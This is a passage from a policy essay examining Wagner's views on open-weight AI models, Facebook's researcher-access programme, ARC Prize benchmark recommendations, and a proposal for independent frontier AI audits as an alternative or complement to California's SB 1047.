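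In a short post in December 2025, Wagner cited CrowdStrike's findings about R1's code as a reason to build American open models. The study gives companies a reason to want an alternative to R1, but it doesn't show that an American model would be free of such problems. The researchers warned that other models might have their own triggers.

Keegan McBride argued on the podcast that AI would become a foundation of the world's economies and governments, and that if the United States wasn't careful, "the rest of the world is going to be running on Chinese AI". He wanted countries with liberal democratic values to build that foundation. Heim doubted that models would tie countries to China. If Meta released something better than DeepSeek tomorrow, he said, many users would quickly switch, whereas data centres and phone networks are hard to replace. Developers have since adopted Chinese models.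 The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI.

The R Street Institute argues that restricting American models sends users to Chinese ones. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Simon Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) calls on the government to make safer American open models a national priority.

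The basic argument for restriction is that anyone can download a published American model, including Chinese labs and the Chinese military. McBride recalled that American lawmakers called the Chinese military's use of an old Llama model a national security threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the White House could also sanction the labs that make Chinese models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

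The case for releasing an American model's weights depends largely on how capable the model is. Withholding a model no better than GLM-5.3 denies China nothing and leaves everyone else with GLM-5.3, but publishing one that is well ahead would give away the American lead. Wagner's argument from the CrowdStrike study only requires releasing models of the first kind, because a model can write safe code for a customer in Tibet without being the best in the world at hacking.

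Much of the American technology industry backed open-weight models in a letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Andreessen Horowitz, the firm Wagner scouts for. ARC Prize and the Abundance Institute are not on the published list, so the letter can't be treated as a statement of Wagner's views, but it makes several of the same arguments. The signatories say that open models let customers evaluate AI for themselves and let a wide community find flaws. They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the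 attackers'.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good, SiliconANGLE reported. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. The signatories also favour rigorous testing, but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Like Wagner in 2025, they do not say which capabilities would justify a restriction.

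## What Wagner supports instead: benchmarks, research access and outside audits

The ARC Prize submission that Wagner signed asks the government to invest in reliable measurements of what models can do. Anyone deciding which capabilities would justify restricting an open model would need those measurements. Wagner had worked on a related problem at Facebook, which wanted to let outsiders study its platform without exposing its users' data.

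### Research access at Facebook

Facebook Open Research and Transparency (FORT) was the company's programme for sharing data with academics. Wagner led product strategy for Facebook's transparency tools, but Chaya Nayak headed FORT, according to Facebook (2021). Nothing published appears to connect Wagner with the disputes over access, so they are evidence only of how access worked when a company controlled it.

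Academics had to apply for the data. Approved researchers connected through a private network to an online workspace and analysed the data there (Li, Pyke and colleagues, 2022, *Introducing the Researcher Platform*). The platform logged what they did and kept them from seeing one another's work. Its newest tool offered billions of data points from public pages, groups, events and posts in the United States and the European Union. At the end of 2021, only about two dozen institutions, all chosen by Meta, could use that tool, according to *Investigating Facebook* (Murgia, Criddle and Murphy, 2021).

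Facebook's contract also let it review drafts before publication and identify confidential information for removal, including information about its own products and technology. Princeton researchers wanted to study how advertisers had targeted voters in 2020, but feared that their main findings would count as confidential, so they gave up the project, according to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*. Facebook replied that hundreds of researchers had signed the contract and that it had not rejected a single paper. That record is reassuring about the papers people wrote, but it doesn't include studies like Princeton's that were abandoned before there was a draft to review.

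A team at New York University collected its own data instead. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for showing them. Facebook warned the team in 2020 that this broke its terms, and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. Clark (2021) objected in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* that the extension also gathered data about people who had never installed it. He said Facebook had offered the team a more comprehensive set of ad data through FORT. Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, had already told Digiday that FORT's data on ad targeting, which she wanted to study, was too restricted.

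Clark also said the shutdown was in line with Facebook's privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. The regulator objected within days. Levine (2021), in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, told Facebook's chief executive that the settlement had not required the shutdown, and noted that the company had since acknowledged this. Facebook had chosen the shutdown itself, perhaps out of sincere concern for privacy.

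Researchers who did get data could not easily tell whether it was complete. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that a data set academics had used for two years covered only about half of Facebook's US users, because Facebook had accidentally left out everyone without detectable political leanings. In an addendum to their earlier research note, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data, and the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The corrected data still supported their main finding, that the data set exaggerated the share of fake news on Facebook because it included only links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times. The error might have changed the results more in a study that depended more on politically inactive users.

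The 2020 election collaboration produced more. Its first four peer-reviewed papers appeared in Science and Nature, and an outside observer followed the work for three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

Wagner has cited her time at Google and Meta as a reason to prefer open models, but she does not appear to have applied the FORT experience to AI. That experience is still relevant to her later proposals, because AI evaluators often depend on a developer for access and permission to publish.

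### What ARC Prize asked the White House for

The submission that Wagner signed in March 2025 made three recommendations. One was that the United States should lead in setting international standards for measuring AI, because countries often copy such standards into their laws and purchasing rules. The submission warned that China was already shaping these standards, and that a Chinese-led system of benchmarks could put American firms at a disadvantage.

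The government should also run a benchmarking hub inside an existing agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The hub would arrange testing with AI labs, maintain a set of benchmarks relevant to security and the economy, and report to Congress on what models can do. Finally, the government should support independent benchmarking organisations, for example through research partnerships and joint working groups on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

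One example of these organisations' work is ARC Prize's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured squares on a grid. A simple puzzle might show three pairs of grids. In each pair, the left grid has green outlines, and the right grid is the same except that yellow fills every closed outline. Outlines with a gap stay empty. The system then gets a new left grid and has to produce the matching right grid, with every square correct. Nobody tells it the rule, and the next puzzle has a different one, so memorised answers are of little use.

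A later version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments and measures how efficiently it learns to handle them. The ARC Prize Foundation says its benchmarks can give early warning of sudden progress. In December 2024 it detected such a jump while testing a preview of OpenAI's o3 model. The foundation says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and the American and British government testing institutes all use its benchmarks.

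A high score on these puzzles is evidence that a system can learn new rules, but finding out whether it would help someone make a weapon requires a separate test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that people commonly infer a broad ability from success on a narrow benchmark. The submission partly allows for this by recommending a variety of benchmarks, but it proposes no result at which the government should act. If the hub told Congress that a new model was much better at hacking, Congress would still have to decide whether to let anyone publish its weights.

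Benchmarks can also speed up the progress they measure. The submission presents this as an advantage, though someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast would see it as a drawback. The submission cites ImageNet, a 2010 image-recognition challenge that gave researchers a common target and led to rapid advances.

The ARC Prize Foundation says the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included all three recommendations. The evidence is strongest for the hub, since by the foundation's account the plan directed NIST and other federal bodies to develop the science of evaluation and build places to test models. The evidence is weaker for standards, because the passage the foundation quotes is about using American diplomacy to "counter authoritarian influence" and doesn't mention benchmarks.

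The similarities noted in the foundation's statement are good evidence that the submission and the plan agree, but they don't prove that the submission influenced the plan. NIST already had an AI institute, which the submission suggested building on. The White House had also asked the public for ideas, so other people could easily have proposed the same things.

### What an auditor would examine

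*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies from the inside, with access to non-public information. Such audits could check things a benchmark can't, such as whether a company protects its model weights from theft or ignores its own safety staff. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes these audits.

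Wagner is one of the paper's 48 authors, listed under the Abundance Institute. According to a note on the first page, each author contributed significant writing, research or review to at least one section, but only Brundage necessarily endorses every claim. Wagner's authorship is therefore good evidence that she takes outside audits seriously and helped with the proposal, but it doesn't show which parts she worked on or whether she agrees with the paper's claims about regulation. Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047, is also an author.

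The auditors would check four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would examine the whole company rather than a single product, because a lab's public chatbot might pass every test while its staff used a more powerful internal model with fewer safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

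| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Closer access to key systems, safety records and staff | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
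| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, with authority to examine any process | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described the two highest levels as not yet feasible. Those levels matter because a company might deceive its auditors. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engines ran cleaner during emissions tests.

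Some of the access arrangements resemble Facebook's. Auditors might work in a secure environment or on company premises, under confidentiality agreements. But Facebook's platform logged researchers' activity, whereas Brundage and colleagues want environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests. A lab could correct factual errors in a draft report but not decide its conclusions. If a lab refused access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what it was withholding.

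These rules would help with the problems at Princeton and New York University. They would do less about an accidental gap like the one in Facebook's data, at least at the lowest level, where auditors mostly trust what the company gives them. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined was the one customers were using.

The proposal leaves out most of what Wagner likes best about open models. It focuses on closed models and says only part of its framework applies to open-weight ones. Anyone can test a published model without an auditor's help, but the weights don't show how carefully the developer tested for dangers before release or whether managers overruled a warning.

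### Voluntary or compulsory

Wagner made her clearest public argument for voluntary checks in 2023, when she was advising Responsible Innovation Labs on commitments for startups. She argued in Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023) that startups have to win customers, and customers want systems they can trust. She also noted that young companies lack the specialist safety teams of large ones. The commitments included auditing and testing, and 35 investors signed up, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023).

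The argument works best where customers can choose between suppliers and would suffer from a failure themselves. An insurer has good reason to avoid a model that mishandles claims. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to turn into a weapon, because most of the victims would be other people. Some frontier developers also have few customers to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not prioritized selling products.

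The paper therefore argues that markets will probably not be enough. It recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. It does not recommend a specific version of a general legal requirement, which would reach companies that markets do not but could also burden developers without making anyone much safer. Wagner could have signed the paper and still preferred voluntary audits. She does not appear to have said publicly whether she would make audits compulsory.

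### Audits and the opposition to SB 1047

Wagner asked the governor to veto a version of SB 1047 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2026. Her support for auditing is compatible with her opposition to the bill if she objected to the legal consequences attached to it.

Suppose an auditor discovers that a lab skipped a test it had promised in its safety plan. Under SB 1047, the lab would have broken the law, because the bill required developers to follow their plans. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order the lab to run the test, and could have sought heavy penalties if the failure had led to a catastrophe. Under the AVERI proposal, the auditor would recommend a remedy, send the full report to the lab's board and make a summary public. The lab might lose customers, insurance or a government contract, but if it could manage without them, it could carry on as before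 unless another law stopped it.

The two schemes also differ in who sets the standard. SB 1047 required reasonable care, and courts would have decided what that meant. The AVERI auditors would compare a company with its own policies, existing regulations and the industry's best practice. The audit approach fits Wagner's complaint that the bill used legal liability to solve a research problem, since auditors could update their methods as the research improved. But a company could make its audit easier to pass by promising less in its policies.

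The paper presents audits as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for liability. It says that many of its recommendations depend on other institutions, including clear rules on who pays for harm caused by AI, and warns that protecting developers from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. An audit could help a negligence rule work better by giving a court a record of what independent experts considered careful at the time. Someone who accepted everything in the paper could still have opposed SB 1047, but not simply because the bill combined audits with liability.

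Wagner's worries about capture and cost also apply to outside audits. In 2024 the working group for which she posted her thread feared that industry would capture SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, with government approval of its standards and the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To guard against capture, they would fill a significant share of the board's seats with people from outside the AI and auditing industries. A $600,000 audit is 0.6% of the $100 million in computing power that a model needed before SB 1047 applied. But the paper defines frontier AI by performance, with no minimum cost, so a small company that built a leading model cheaply would face the same audit fee with much less money to pay it.

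### Who can refuse

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, outside testing of frontier AI was voluntary and only a few developers took part. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Those with more access depended on the companies' goodwill, and sometimes on their money. These evaluators have a reason to be lenient, since a company might not invite them back after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues suggest finding ways to pay auditors that don't leave them financially dependent on the companies they examine.

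Edelson described the same weakness to Congress after Facebook disabled her team's accounts. She said the company was willing to cut off access when research threatened to embarrass it. Facebook disputed that motive, but it could end the project whatever its reason.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues more broadly that companies can use evaluations and open-source releases to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Wagner supports both practices and opposed a binding law, so her position could have this effect, whatever her intentions. The objection is strongest against tests that a developer designs or pays for, and weaker against a government hub like the one in the ARC Prize submission, which could choose its own tests and publish results that companies disliked.

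Open weights remove part of the problem, because a developer that has published a model can't stop critics from testing it, as DeepSeek could not stop CrowdStrike. But critics can start only after the weights are public, when it is too late to withhold them. An outsider who wants to examine a dangerous model before its release needs either the developer's permission or a law that requires the developer to give access.
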